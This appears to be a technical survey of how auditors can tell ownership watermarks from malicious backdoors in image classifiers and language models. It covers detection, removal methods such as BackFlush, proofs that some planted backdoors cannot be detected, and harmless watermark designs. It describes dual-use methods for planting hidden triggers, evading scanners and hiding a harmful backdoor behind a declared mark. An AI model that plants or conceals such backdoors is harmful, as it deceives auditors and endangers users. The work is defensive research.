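When a scanner flags a model, the supplier may say that the backdoor is an ownership mark, and the auditor may be unable to check. Owners have good reason to keep triggers secret, and a supplier that fine-tuned somebody else's model may not know what the original developer planted. If the auditor accepts the explanation, an attacker can get a model approved by giving the same one. But if the auditor cleans every suspicious model, honest owners lose their proof of ownership.

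A pass can't mean "no backdoor" either, since scanners miss many marks.

The numbers in the following example are invented. An auditor checks 1,000 models: 200 have an ownership mark, five have a malicious backdoor, and 795 have neither. The scanner catches 90% of marks and 90% of malicious backdoors, and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. On average, the results are:

| Type of model | Number | Flagged | Passed |
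|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership mark | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Malicious backdoor | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| No backdoor | 795 | 39.75 | 755.25 |

Only 4.5 of about 224 flags, or 2%, are for malicious backdoors. If the 200 owners had left their models unmarked, the scanner would flag about 50 clean models and the same 4.5 malicious ones, so 8% of flags would be for malicious backdoors. With the marks, the auditor therefore has to investigate 50 flagged models for each malicious one, instead of 12. The marks also make a pass less reliable, since about one approved model in 38 has a working backdoor, compared with one in 1,900 if nobody used marks.

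Real scanners detect some marks better than others. If all 200 marks were lists of abstract images and the scanner missed every one, about 10% of flagged models would be malicious, but about one in five approved models would have a backdoor. Those backdoors would be of little use to an attacker, though.

Experiments on language models confirm that a flag is weak evidence of intent. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner that labels models backdoored, suspicious or clean. It labelled four of five backdoored models backdoored, and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models suspicious. The scanner labels a model backdoored only if it finds a recognisable action in the output, such as a request to open the calculator program. It would probably label a model suspicious, like the clean ones, if the trigger only printed an owner's name.

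In a separate test, Tanveer compared the parameters of three altered Llama models with those of the original. Two had backdoors and one had only harmless extra training, but the comparison flagged all three. The harmless model looked almost the same as the one whose backdoor came from altered training data. Both had changes in 196 blocks of parameters, and their largest outlier scores were 14.08 and 14.64.

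Reading a model's output may tell an auditor more. When Tanveer generated 39 texts from the model trained on altered data, 31 contained the phrase that its backdoor was meant to produce, and none contained the trigger. An auditor could learn what text a hidden trigger produces without knowing the trigger. If that text were a licence notice, it would support the supplier's claim that the backdoor is a watermark, though it wouldn't rule out a second backdoor. The same test recovered nothing from the other backdoored model.

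### Removing attacks while keeping the mark

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaning method for language models that removes attacks but leaves marks intact. An auditor with such a method wouldn't need to tell the two apart.

BackFlush starts with detection, based on the observation that a model with a backdoor learns another one more easily. The auditor invents a new trigger and answer, starts training both the suspect model and a clean baseline on them, and compares their losses. The suspect counts as backdoored if

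L(clean baseline) − L(suspect) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Rachapudi and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with nine backdoors. Its loss was clearly lower than the clean model's at first, but the gap closed within the first 20 training steps. The gap was about as large when the model had a single backdoor. They give neither a value for τ nor a false-alarm rate.

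The removal method first trains the suspect model on ordinary trivia questions and an auxiliary set of science questions. It then makes the model unlearn the science questions while continuing to train it on the trivia. This also largely removes backdoors that were already in the model.

Rachapudi and colleagues first tried unlearning by gradient ascent, which rewards the model for getting the auxiliary questions wrong:

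loss = L(ordinary) − L(auxiliary)

This removed the backdoors but also the watermark. The second term has no lower limit, because the model can always become more wrong, so training keeps lowering it. Rachapudi and colleagues think this damages parameters indiscriminately, including those that hold the watermark.

Their alternative rotates the model's internal representation of the auxiliary questions. If h is the average activation in the last layer for those questions and h₀ is its value at the start of the second phase, the loss is

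loss = L(ordinary) + 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The rotation part of the loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when h points the opposite way, which took about 100 batches. After that, it no longer pushes h to change. This is a plausible reason why the watermark survived, though the researchers didn't test it separately.

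They compared both versions with seven earlier defences on Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the range across the three. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, in this case short stories, so lower is better.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Perplexity | Watermark verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.27–98.53% | 5.50–5.83 | Yes |
| BEEAR | 30.00–33.47% | 10.01–11.32 | Yes |
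| Locphylax | 13.28–27.12% | 8.73–10.59 | Yes |
| Five other earlier defences | 20.23–60.00% | 8.37–16.14 | No |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.36–2.27% | 9.16–11.37 | No |
| BackFlush, rotation | 0.73–0.98% | 6.13–7.28 | Yes |

Rotation gave the best result on every measure in the table, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than two percentage points. It also worked on all four kinds of trigger tested: typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns. But two earlier defences, BEEAR and Locphylax, also kept the watermark, so BackFlush's advantage is that it removes far more of the attack. It's unclear how large the models were, because the description of the tests gives one billion parameters for Llama and Qwen, while the results list versions with eight and seven billion.

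The detector is less useful for audits than these results suggest. An auditor may be able to find a clean baseline for a fine-tuned open model, but not for a model that a company trained privately from scratch. Rachapudi and colleagues also assume that owners watermark every model when they create it. If the baseline is watermarked too, the detector responds to whatever somebody added after the mark. In practice, only some models have watermarks, and a marked model might learn the auditor's test trigger faster than an unmarked baseline. The detector would then flag the mark as an attack, but the paper does not test this case.

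Rachapudi and colleagues also don't say which watermark survived. They define it only as a signature that someone with a secret key can verify, with a yes-or-no result. Their introduction describes ownership marks as triggers that produce licensing messages, but their review of earlier work covers marks hidden in a model's choice of words. A mark added by the software that chooses each word would survive any change to the parameters. Six of the defences erased their watermark, which suggests that at least part of it was in the parameters, but it may or may not have been a backdoor.

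If the watermark was a backdoor, it is unclear why it survived a procedure that removed about 99% of the other backdoors. The attackers in the tests added theirs by fine-tuning a model that was already watermarked. The watermark may have survived because its owner planted it earlier or more firmly, or because it was a different kind of change. None of these explanations depends on the owner's intentions. The rotation procedure doesn't use the owner's key or examine what a trigger does, so a malicious backdoor built the same way as the watermark would probably survive too, though Rachapudi and colleagues didn't test one.

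BackFlush might well remove the ownership mark in *Backdoor4Good*, a rare trigger with a fixed reply, because that mark came from light fine-tuning of a finished model, much as the attacks in the BackFlush tests did. An owner can't assume that a defence that preserved one unnamed watermark will preserve theirs.

### Declaring the mark to an auditor

A more direct solution is for the owner to tell the auditor about the mark. Like an ownership claim, this declaration needs a dated commitment to be credible. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on networks that process graphs, sets out a procedure for ownership disputes. Each owner commits in advance to the secret material, the test and its threshold. In a dispute, each claimant reveals these to an independent auditor, who checks them against the earlier commitment, records which model file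 is being examined and runs the test unchanged. If two claimants pass, or an earlier commitment is missing, the result is inconclusive. The auditor should also consider training records, licences and release dates.

*DAWN* (2019) also links each watermark to the model by having the owner register their hashes together. A judge keeps the submitted data confidential, and could be a program running in a part of a processor that the machine's operator can't inspect. In Huiying Li and colleagues' scheme for piracy-resistant marks, the owner submits a digital signature. The trusted authority confirms that the signature belongs to the named owner, then checks that the model responds to the pattern derived from the signature.

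The same steps would work for a security audit before a model goes into use. If the trigger matches the commitment and produces the declared answer, the auditor knows who registered the backdoor, when, and what it does. In the invented example, if owners declared all their marks honestly, the auditor could account for the 180 flagged marks and would learn of the 20 that the scanner missed. About 44 flags would remain unexplained, and about 10% of those would be malicious.

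Matching a scan to a declaration can be difficult, though, because trigger generalisation means a scanner may recover a patch that looks nothing like the declared one, even if the model has only one backdoor. The auditor could remove the declared mark from a test copy and scan again. If the unexplained patch still worked, the declaration wouldn't account for it. If it stopped working, the patch and the mark might come from the same backdoor, or the removal might also have damaged a second one.

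A dishonest owner can simply declare a malicious backdoor as an ownership mark. A patch that makes a model read stop signs as speed-limit signs works just as well after it is registered, and Ngo and colleagues tested one signature-based design both as an attack and as an ownership mark. An auditor can't determine the owner's intentions but can add the trigger to ordinary inputs and measure what it lets an attacker do. A rule based on that measurement could accept lists of abstract images and reject patches, whoever planted them.

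The other way is to declare one backdoor and plant another. In *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, Luo and Chow (2024) show how easily permission to plant a mark can be abused. They simulated 20 participants jointly training image classifiers, each allowed to plant a mark to prove their contribution. Half planted malicious backdoors instead. On four image datasets, the honest marks worked at least 96% of the time and the malicious backdoors at least 95%.

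Luo and Chow's remedy, Sanitizer, works without trying to tell the two groups apart. The central server recovers a trigger from each participant's model during training. It then retrains the shared model to ignore these triggers on ordinary pictures and respond to them only on artificial backgrounds, a different solid colour for each participant. Marks then worked at least 94% of the time on their own backgrounds, while the attacks' success on ordinary pictures fell to between 1.6% and 13.8%, about the level of guessing. The classifiers were 2.8 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate than ones without backdoors. The server could do this because it saw every participant's model throughout training, whereas an auditor usually sees only the finished model.

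Declarations also concentrate secrets in one place. The scheme from Adi and colleagues already relies on a judge to keep one owner's triggers confidential, and an auditor holding the triggers of 200 models would be a more attractive target. It would therefore be safer for an independent body to receive the declarations and tell customers only what it found, especially since a customer may turn out to be the thief.

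### Backdoors that no feasible inspection can find

The hardest case for an auditor is a backdoor that its owner doesn't declare and no scanner could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors exist under certain assumptions. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

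One of their results applies to every classifier, but only against auditors who are limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. It uses the signature checker that Ngo and colleagues later adapted, and it assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. An auditor who reads the parameters could still notice the checker, because the design does not hide it.

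The stronger result holds even if the auditor has all the parameters and the training data. It covers a simple two-class network that uses random Fourier features and decides by the sign of a score:

score(x) = Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

An honest trainer draws each vector g_i at random from a bell curve and learns only the weights w_i. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the g_i so that each product g_i · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. The whole score changes sign, so the network gives the opposite answer. The same small change works on any input.

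To detect this, an auditor would have to notice that the g_i follow a regular pattern along one unknown direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way to notice the pattern would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on those problems being hard to solve. The researchers prove a similar result for another type of network with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption, which concerns hidden patterns in random graphs.

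A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by changing only the random numbers used in training, while using exactly the data and algorithm that the customer specified. An audit of the training records would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. The customer could supply these numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them, but this works only if the customer also dictates how to train the model.

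These proofs don't explain why scanners miss ordinary ownership marks. They cover networks whose random first layer stays fixed, while in most modern networks every layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues also say that backdoors planted through altered training data, as most ownership marks are, would probably not be undetectable. The Fourier design would also make a poor ownership mark, because anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it on every input.

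Four years later, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to a class of deep networks. They also point out that the key in the Fourier design gives its holder less power than it seems to, since others can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples without it. Their own backdoor is a secret vector z that makes two different inputs produce almost the same output:

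‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here M is the network, δ is a very small number, and the bars denote the distance between the two outputs. The holder of z can create false matches, which would be serious in a system that compares faces or documents, but can't choose an answer.

The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses n input numbers into m, later layers that do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The probability distributions of backdoored and honest networks' parameters then differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input strongly, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a network had been tampered with. Finding such a pair of inputs without z is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

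Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the same secret to prove ownership. The owner sends the network two inputs, a string of zeros and z, which nobody else could have found, and shows that the outputs nearly match. The researchers recommend a zero-knowledge version for repeated use, because anyone who sees this proof can also add z to any other input. An auditor could not find the mark either unless the owner disclosed it, and disclosure would confirm that the owner can create false matches at will.

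Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a related backdoor is undetectable in widely used image classifiers such as ResNet-18 and Vision Transformers (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026).

Backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning are more exposed to an audit. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers someone who plants a rule for recognising triggers by training a model on labelled examples of it. If the model learns the rule, an auditor with as many examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, nobody can plant it this way.

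Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew when the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when the rule depended on a key believed to be cryptographically hard to learn.

Most ownership marks fall into the poisoned group, so an owner who plants a pattern trigger can't rely on cryptography to hide its rule from a well-informed auditor. But Kaneko's result concerns reconstruction, not whether an auditor can detect a backdoor. It also assumes that the auditor already has labelled triggers, which an owner could provide as part of a declaration but an attacker wouldn't.

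It's sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (where results wrap around after n − 1, as on a clock) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks for

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

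The u cancels out, so the result should still be x + y. Each attempt calls the program three times, so an attempt fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost always right. Planting an error at one particular x and y achieves nothing, because the user never runs the program on that pair directly.

The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct answers follow a fairly simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Recognising photographs requires a far more complex rule. Where the methods apply, they would almost certainly erase ownership marks too. They guarantee that users get essentially the same answers whether or not the original model had a backdoor, and the owner's proof depends on a difference in those answers.

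### What defence procurement rules require

US law now requires some assurance against tampered models in defence procurement, but the two sections on AI security in the defence act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, mention neither backdoors nor ownership marks. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt an AI security policy. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

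Section 1512 doesn't specify whose permission counts. A supplier might argue that its ownership mark is authorised, and the Pentagon might reply that it never authorised a backdoor in a model it bought.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the Defense Department acquires, including parameters and training data. Contractors will have to follow its practices. The framework must cover data poisoning, adversarial tampering and the theft of AI systems. Ownership marks are relevant to both tampering and theft, but the section neither requires suppliers to declare them nor sets rules for how auditors should treat them.

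Section 1533 may lead to more detailed tests. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the section requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, by June 2027.

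## Constraining the answer that a trigger produces

An auditor who can't establish why somebody planted a backdoor can still measure what its trigger does, so some owners try to plant a backdoor whose trigger does very little. The designs range from a trigger that causes random errors to one that only makes a model output its maker's name. Most still let the owner prove ownership, but often only if the suspect service returns more than a final label, or if the thief trained the model much as the owner expected. The measurements on fixed phrases come from language models, and the rest come from image classifiers.

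### Errors that nobody can steer

In the untargeted watermark that Yiming Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, the publisher stamps a small black-and-white square on 10% of the training images, as in an ordinary dataset watermark, but gives each stamped image a random label rather than giving them all the same target label. A network trained on this dataset learns that the square makes the true label unlikely, but not which label to give instead. Someone who finds the square can make the network fail but shouldn't be able to choose which wrong label it gives.

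To measure how scattered the errors are, Li and colleagues define prediction dispersibility. Take all the triggered images whose true class is j, and let p_i be the share of them that the network assigns to label i. The entropy of these shares is

E_j = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

Dispersibility is the average of E_j over all classes, weighted by the number of images in each. It is 0 if all the images in each class get the same label, and reaches its maximum, ln K (about 2.303 for ten classes), if the network spreads each class evenly over all K labels. Raising e to the power of the dispersibility gives an equivalent number of equally likely labels, which is easier to picture.

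A careful user might notice the wrong labels in the published dataset, so Li and colleagues also built a version that keeps every label correct. It uses gradient matching, where a gradient is the direction in which one training step would move the network's parameters. The publisher alters some images very slightly, so that a training step on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as a step that teaches the network to give scattered answers to stamped images. The table shows results for an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10.

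| Watermark | Labels of marked images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Dispersibility | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.53% | – | – | – |
| Fixed target label | Changed | 91.52% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Untargeted | Random | 90.59% | 92.30% | 2.2548 | 9.5 |
| Untargeted | Correct | 86.99% | 89.80% | 1.2641 | 3.5 |

With random labels, the errors are almost as scattered as they can be, and the mark lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, compared with one for a fixed target label. The version with correct labels lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, and its errors are only as varied as an even choice among three or four labels, so someone who stamps an image could often guess the result. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, where the maximum dispersibility is 3.91, the random-label version scored 2.72 and the correct-label version 2.40. Accuracy fell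 from 67.30% to 62.60% and 59.64%, respectively.

One objection is that the network still fails. At an attack success rate of 92.30%, the square makes it misclassify more than nine in ten of the images that carry it. A car that misreads a stop sign may fail to stop, whichever wrong sign it reports. *HoneyImage* (2025) raises the same objection to backdoor watermarks in general, arguing that errors on verification images can hurt the dataset's legitimate users.

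A second weakness is that dispersibility describes a whole class of images, while a network normally gives any one image the same label every time. An attacker who can query the model first could stamp 20 different photographs of a stop sign and keep one that produces the label they want. If all ten labels are equally likely, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will work. The mark therefore protects best against an attacker who gets only one try.

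To verify ownership, the publisher takes images that the suspect model classifies correctly, adds the square, and measures how far the probability of the true label falls. For the random-label version, the probability fell by an average of 0.76 across 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a p-value of 10^−36. Twenty images gave a p-value of 10^−7. The version with correct labels had a p-value of 10^−14 with 100 images, and a weaker 0.0032 with 30 images from the ImageNet subset.

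The test has to ignore small falls in the true label's probability, because any unfamiliar patch can lower a classifier's confidence. Yiming Li and colleagues tested a model trained on the correct-label version with a pattern that its dataset had never contained, and the probability of the true label still fell by 0.19 on average. When the test required a fall of more than 0.10, it wrongly reported a match, with a p-value of 0.0049. The p-value rose to 0.13 with a margin of 0.15, and to 0.97 with the 0.25 margin they chose. A publisher who set the margin too low could therefore accuse the wrong company. A fixed target label carries less of this risk, since a random patch seldom pushes images towards one particular label.

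Random labels also make the mark harder for a lawful user to find. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the real trigger from a classifier with a fixed target label, but only meaningless patterns from both untargeted versions. STRIP detects triggers by their low entropy, which averaged 0.0093 for the fixed-label mark and 1.54 and 1.20 for the untargeted ones. The untargeted trigger is therefore somewhat less dangerous to the user, but a scanner would no longer warn them about it.

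Some designers don't accept this constraint. *X-Mark* (2026) describes a watermark for medical image datasets that proves ownership by making a model assign marked images from other classes to a target class. Such a forced error could mean a wrong diagnosis.

### Correct answers that an unmarked model gets wrong

Guo and colleagues define a harmful degree, H, which counts the verification images that a marked model gets wrong. A mark with a low H therefore has to be detectable from correct answers, so they looked for pictures that an ordinary classifier gets wrong and trained the marked model to get them right. They call the result a domain watermark, where a domain is roughly a visual style.

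The publisher first trains a small network to redraw photographs in a style that makes classifiers mislabel them. The redrawn picture shows the same object, but one term in the training loss minimizes the information that the classifier's internal features for it share with those for the original. A second term keeps the features of each class from drifting too far, so that a redrawn cat doesn't turn into something else.

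The redrawn pictures look odd, and a thief could pick them out of a dataset, so the publisher doesn't release them. Instead, it changes 10% of the ordinary photographs by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel and leaves their labels correct. It chooses the changes so that training on these photographs teaches the classifier to handle the redrawn style. It also tries to limit improvement on other unfamiliar styles, since a general improvement wouldn't point to this publisher.

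The formula for relative harmful degree in Guo and colleagues' preprint has the marked model in both terms, which would always give zero, but the reported values subtract the unmarked model's error rate from the marked model's. On CIFAR-10, the unmarked model got 13% of the redrawn pictures right, an error rate of 87%. The marked model's error rate was 10%, and 0.10 − 0.87 gives the reported −0.77. In the table, verification success is the share of test images that receive the answer the mark is meant to produce, which for the domain watermark is the true label.

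| Dataset | Watermark | Clean accuracy | Verification success | H | Relative H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed target label | 91.54% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, random labels | 91.47% | 84.52% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Domain watermark | 90.86% | 90.45% | 0.10 | −0.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fixed target label | 60.02% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Untargeted, random labels | 56.14% | 84.09% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
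| Tiny-ImageNet | Domain watermark | 59.10% | 58.06% | 0.42 | −0.52 |

An H of 0.10 is barely above the model's ordinary error rate on CIFAR-10. Someone who learns the secret style can make pictures that the model classifies unusually well, which is no use for an attack.

The weaker result on Tiny-ImageNet follows from the design, which uses correct answers as proof of ownership. A model that gets only 59% of ordinary photographs right can't be expected to do better on redrawn ones. Guo and colleagues call the lower success rate an "unavoidable sacrifice for harmlessness". But the evidence depends on how much better the marked model does than other models, and the unmarked model got only 6% of the redrawn pictures right. The marked model would get about 12 of 20 such pictures right. If each answer is independent, an unmarked model with a 6% success rate would do as well about twice in ten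 billion attempts.

Guo and colleagues' test compares the probability of the true label before and after redrawing. On CIFAR-10, redrawing lowered that probability by 0.04 in the marked model, but by about 0.8 in both an unmarked model and a model marked with a different style. The p-value for the marked model was 10^−54. On Tiny-ImageNet, the probability fell by 0.10 in the marked model, 0.67 in the unmarked model and 0.50 in the model marked with the other style, and the p-value was 10^−6. The mark survived further training on clean images with little change.

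The domain watermark could still lead to a false accusation. A model trained honestly on more varied pictures might correctly classify pictures in the redrawn style, which would make its owner look like a thief. The risk grows as training methods improve, because later classifiers may be able to handle a style that today's cannot.

### A change in confidence

*EntropyMark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier harmless marks can still affect a model's predictions. Its mark is meant to keep the predicted label the same and make the model more confident in it. Suppose a three-class model gives an image probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If a trigger changes them to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the label stays the same, but the entropy of the probabilities falls from 0.80 to 0.23, which is the kind of difference the owner looks for.

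The publisher plants the mark with an encoder, a network that hides faint patterns in images. Over two rounds, the publisher trains a stand-in classifier on the marked dataset, then adjusts the encoder so the patterns affect the classifier as intended. All the labels stay correct. To test a suspect model, the publisher adds an 8 × 8 pixel black-and-white square to images from one class and compares the entropies.

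According to the supplementary material to *EntropyMark*, the mark had a success rate of 82.47% on CIFAR-10 and 66.70% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images was 87.79% and 71.35%, respectively. Other figures there imply that an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier reaches about 93%, so a mark designed to leave predictions unchanged may lower accuracy by about five percentage points. The table gives p-values for the ownership test on CIFAR-10, where a low value should appear only in the second column.

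| Condition | Marked model, right trigger | Unmarked model | Marked model, other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0017 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 2 × 2 pixel square | 0.2104 | 1.0000 | 0.9948 |
| Central cropping in training | 0.1651 | 1.0000 | 0.7537 |
| Random cropping in training | 0.4933 | 0.6059 | 0.7213 |
| Training that discourages confidence | 0.3323 | 1.0000 | 0.9934 |
| The same, more strongly | 0.4293 | 1.0000 | 0.6285 |

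Sun and colleagues count all of these as successful verification, apparently because the marked model always has the lowest p-value. But only the first result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. An innocent model might produce a p-value as low as 0.49 about half the time. Random cropping is routinely used to expand a small set of training images, so a thief could defeat the mark without knowing it exists.

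The method is also sensitive to how strongly the publisher pushes the entropy. Halving the setting that controls this from its standard value raised the p-value from 0.0017 to 0.9994. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends heavily on which images the owner uses, and that it separates marked from unmarked models less clearly than most marks with changed labels. The test also needs the suspect model's probabilities, not just its final label.

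A leaked trigger would do little harm if it only made correct answers more confident, but it would do more if it also raised confidence in wrong ones. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a radiologist only when the model is unsure, so a wrong answer given with high confidence could go unchecked.

### Preset answers on random noise

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025) criticises the statistical tests behind earlier dataset watermarks because they assume, without proof, that a model not trained on the dataset will behave in a certain way on the verification images. The researchers wanted a test whose false-alarm rate they could calculate in advance.

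Bouaziz and colleagues watermark a dataset with secret keys. Each key is an image of random noise paired with a label drawn at random from the dataset's classes. The keys resemble the 2018 list of abstract images, but the publisher has to plant them through the dataset, without controlling anyone's training. Bouaziz and colleagues call their method "non-backdoor" because it doesn't change the answers to natural pictures. But the network still learns preset answers to particular inputs, so it carries a small fixed trigger set.

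The noise images never appear in the published dataset. For each key, the publisher takes ordinary photographs that already have the key's label and alters them slightly, again by gradient matching. The aim is to maximise

cos(∇L(key image, key label), Σ ∇L(altered photograph, true label))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the sum runs over the photographs assigned to that key. When the cosine is close to 1, a training step on the photographs also teaches the network the key. A further term keeps the alterations hard to see.

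Because the labels are random, a model without the watermark can match them only by chance. If the owner counts a match whenever a key's label is among the model's top k answers out of c classes, each key matches with probability k/c. The calculation used for the abstract images then gives the chance of several matches, with k/c in place of 1/c.

With 1,000 classes and the top ten answers, each key has a 1% chance of matching by luck, so nine matches out of ten would happen about once in 10^17 tests. The publisher generates 20 keys and keeps the ten that work best in preparation, which might favour labels that networks tend to give to noise. Even if an owner allows for this by counting all 20 keys, the probability of nine matches is only about 10^−13.

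In the 2024 preprint, Bouaziz and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, a much harder task than CIFAR-10. They altered 0.1% of the images. When the publisher and suspect used the same small vision transformer (a newer design than the ResNets in most of these experiments) and the same training recipe, 87.5% of the keys matched on average. Accuracy was 64.2% with and without the mark. The reported p-value of about 10^−60 combines four separately trained models, so an owner with only one suspect model would have weaker evidence, though still far stronger than a court would need.

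The result depends heavily on how well the publisher anticipates the suspect's training. The publisher and the suspect use the same recipe only in the first row below. In the other rows, they vary the training images in different ways.

| Publisher's network | Suspect's network | Keys matched in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Small transformer | 87.5% |
| Small transformer | Small transformer | 32.5% |
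| Small transformer | Medium transformer | 60.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 15.0% |
| Tiny transformer | ResNet-50 | 12.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Small transformer | 10.0% |

Three matches out of ten would occur by chance about once in 9,000 tests, so they are still good evidence. One match would occur by chance about once in ten tests, so a thief who chose a different type of network would probably escape detection. Bouaziz and colleagues also leave open what happens when the thief trains on only part of the dataset or mixes it with others, and a company building a commercial model might well do both.

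Someone who obtains the keys gains almost nothing. The keys are ten pictures of noise, and in the best case above, only one in ten produced its preset label as the model's first answer. The harmful degree doesn't apply here, as with abstract images. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025), by Meta researchers, adapts the method to sound and alters 1% of an audio dataset.

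The alterations are still hidden in data that other people will use, and the usual detection tools didn't single them out. A user who found them couldn't know that they were harmless. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, warn that well-meant poisoning can cause misunderstandings and conflicts, and argue that people who use it should openly claim the datasets they alter.

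### A fixed phrase from a language model

A language model can return a whole sentence, so its owner can make the trigger produce a harmless one, such as the fixed ownership reply in *Backdoor4Good*. Yige Li and colleagues tested this mark on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Averaged over three training runs, all four models gave the reply 100% of the time with the trigger and 0% without it.

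Adding the mark took between 138 and 236 seconds of training because the training adjusted only a small set of extra parameters. The researchers report that the models kept their general abilities, but the scores were uneven. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the Qwen model with the ownership mark scored 0.76, while the same model with a trigger for refusing harmful requests scored 0.86.

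A specific phrase is strong evidence because an unrelated language model has practically no chance of producing an agreed string of characters, whereas a ten-class model can return a preset label by luck. However, the owner may be unable to put the trigger in the system prompt, where it is known to work. Some services let customers write their own system prompts, but a thief could run one that accepts only ordinary messages. The thief could also block any reply that contains the owner's phrase.

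Later training can weaken the mark too. It mostly survived fine-tuning on general instructions but was more fragile after fine-tuning on computer code. When the mark failed, the model usually didn't respond to the trigger, rather than behaving strangely. Yige Li and colleagues expect the mark to last best where nobody substantially rewrites the system instructions, but a thief has no reason to keep them unchanged.

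Having the ownership trigger produce a harmless phrase is a safeguard only as long as nobody changes the phrase. *Backdoor4Good* used the same training recipe for its three other triggers, including the one for privileged medical answers. On the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough to install any of the four behaviours almost perfectly. Someone with the model's parameters and the ownership trigger could therefore very probably retrain the model so that the trigger produces something else, though *Backdoor4Good* didn't test this.

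Such a person could just as easily plant a new trigger, so the owner's mark adds little to their power beyond the brief head start that Rachapudi and colleagues measured. A thief could also reuse the owner's trigger to make the model name a different company, which would spoil the owner's proof and might support a rival claim. And if the owner had declared the trigger to auditors, an attacker could hide a harmful answer behind it, so the auditor would have to test the exact copy that a customer plans to use.

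A harmless mark does not rule out a harmful backdoor in the same model. When Yige Li and colleagues trained each model with all four triggers, every trigger worked almost perfectly in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models. In Gemma, the trigger for privileged answers became much less reliable, but the other three still worked.

### Whether less harm means weaker proof

Proof of ownership is stronger when marked models behave more differently from unmarked ones, but that difference needn't be harmful. On CIFAR-10, the domain watermark caused far fewer errors than the untargeted mark with random labels, yet its p-value was 10^−54, compared with 10^−36 for the untargeted mark. The comparison is rough because the results come from different networks, but it gives no sign that the less harmful mark provides weaker proof.

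Bouaziz and colleagues tested both noise and natural test photographs as keys. Noise was less harmful, because using photographs would have planted errors on real pictures, and it also worked better. 87.5% of the noise keys matched, compared with only 27.5% of the photographs. A likely reason is that a network already classifies photographs confidently, and the altered training images have to overcome that.

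A trigger can also be useful to its owner while being too unreliable for an attacker. *Dataset ownership verification with invisible backdoors* (2025) describes marks that seldom change the predicted label. The owner trains a second network to recognise the small differences between a suspect model's probabilities for marked and clean versions of the same picture. Verification succeeded 94.61% of the time on average across four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

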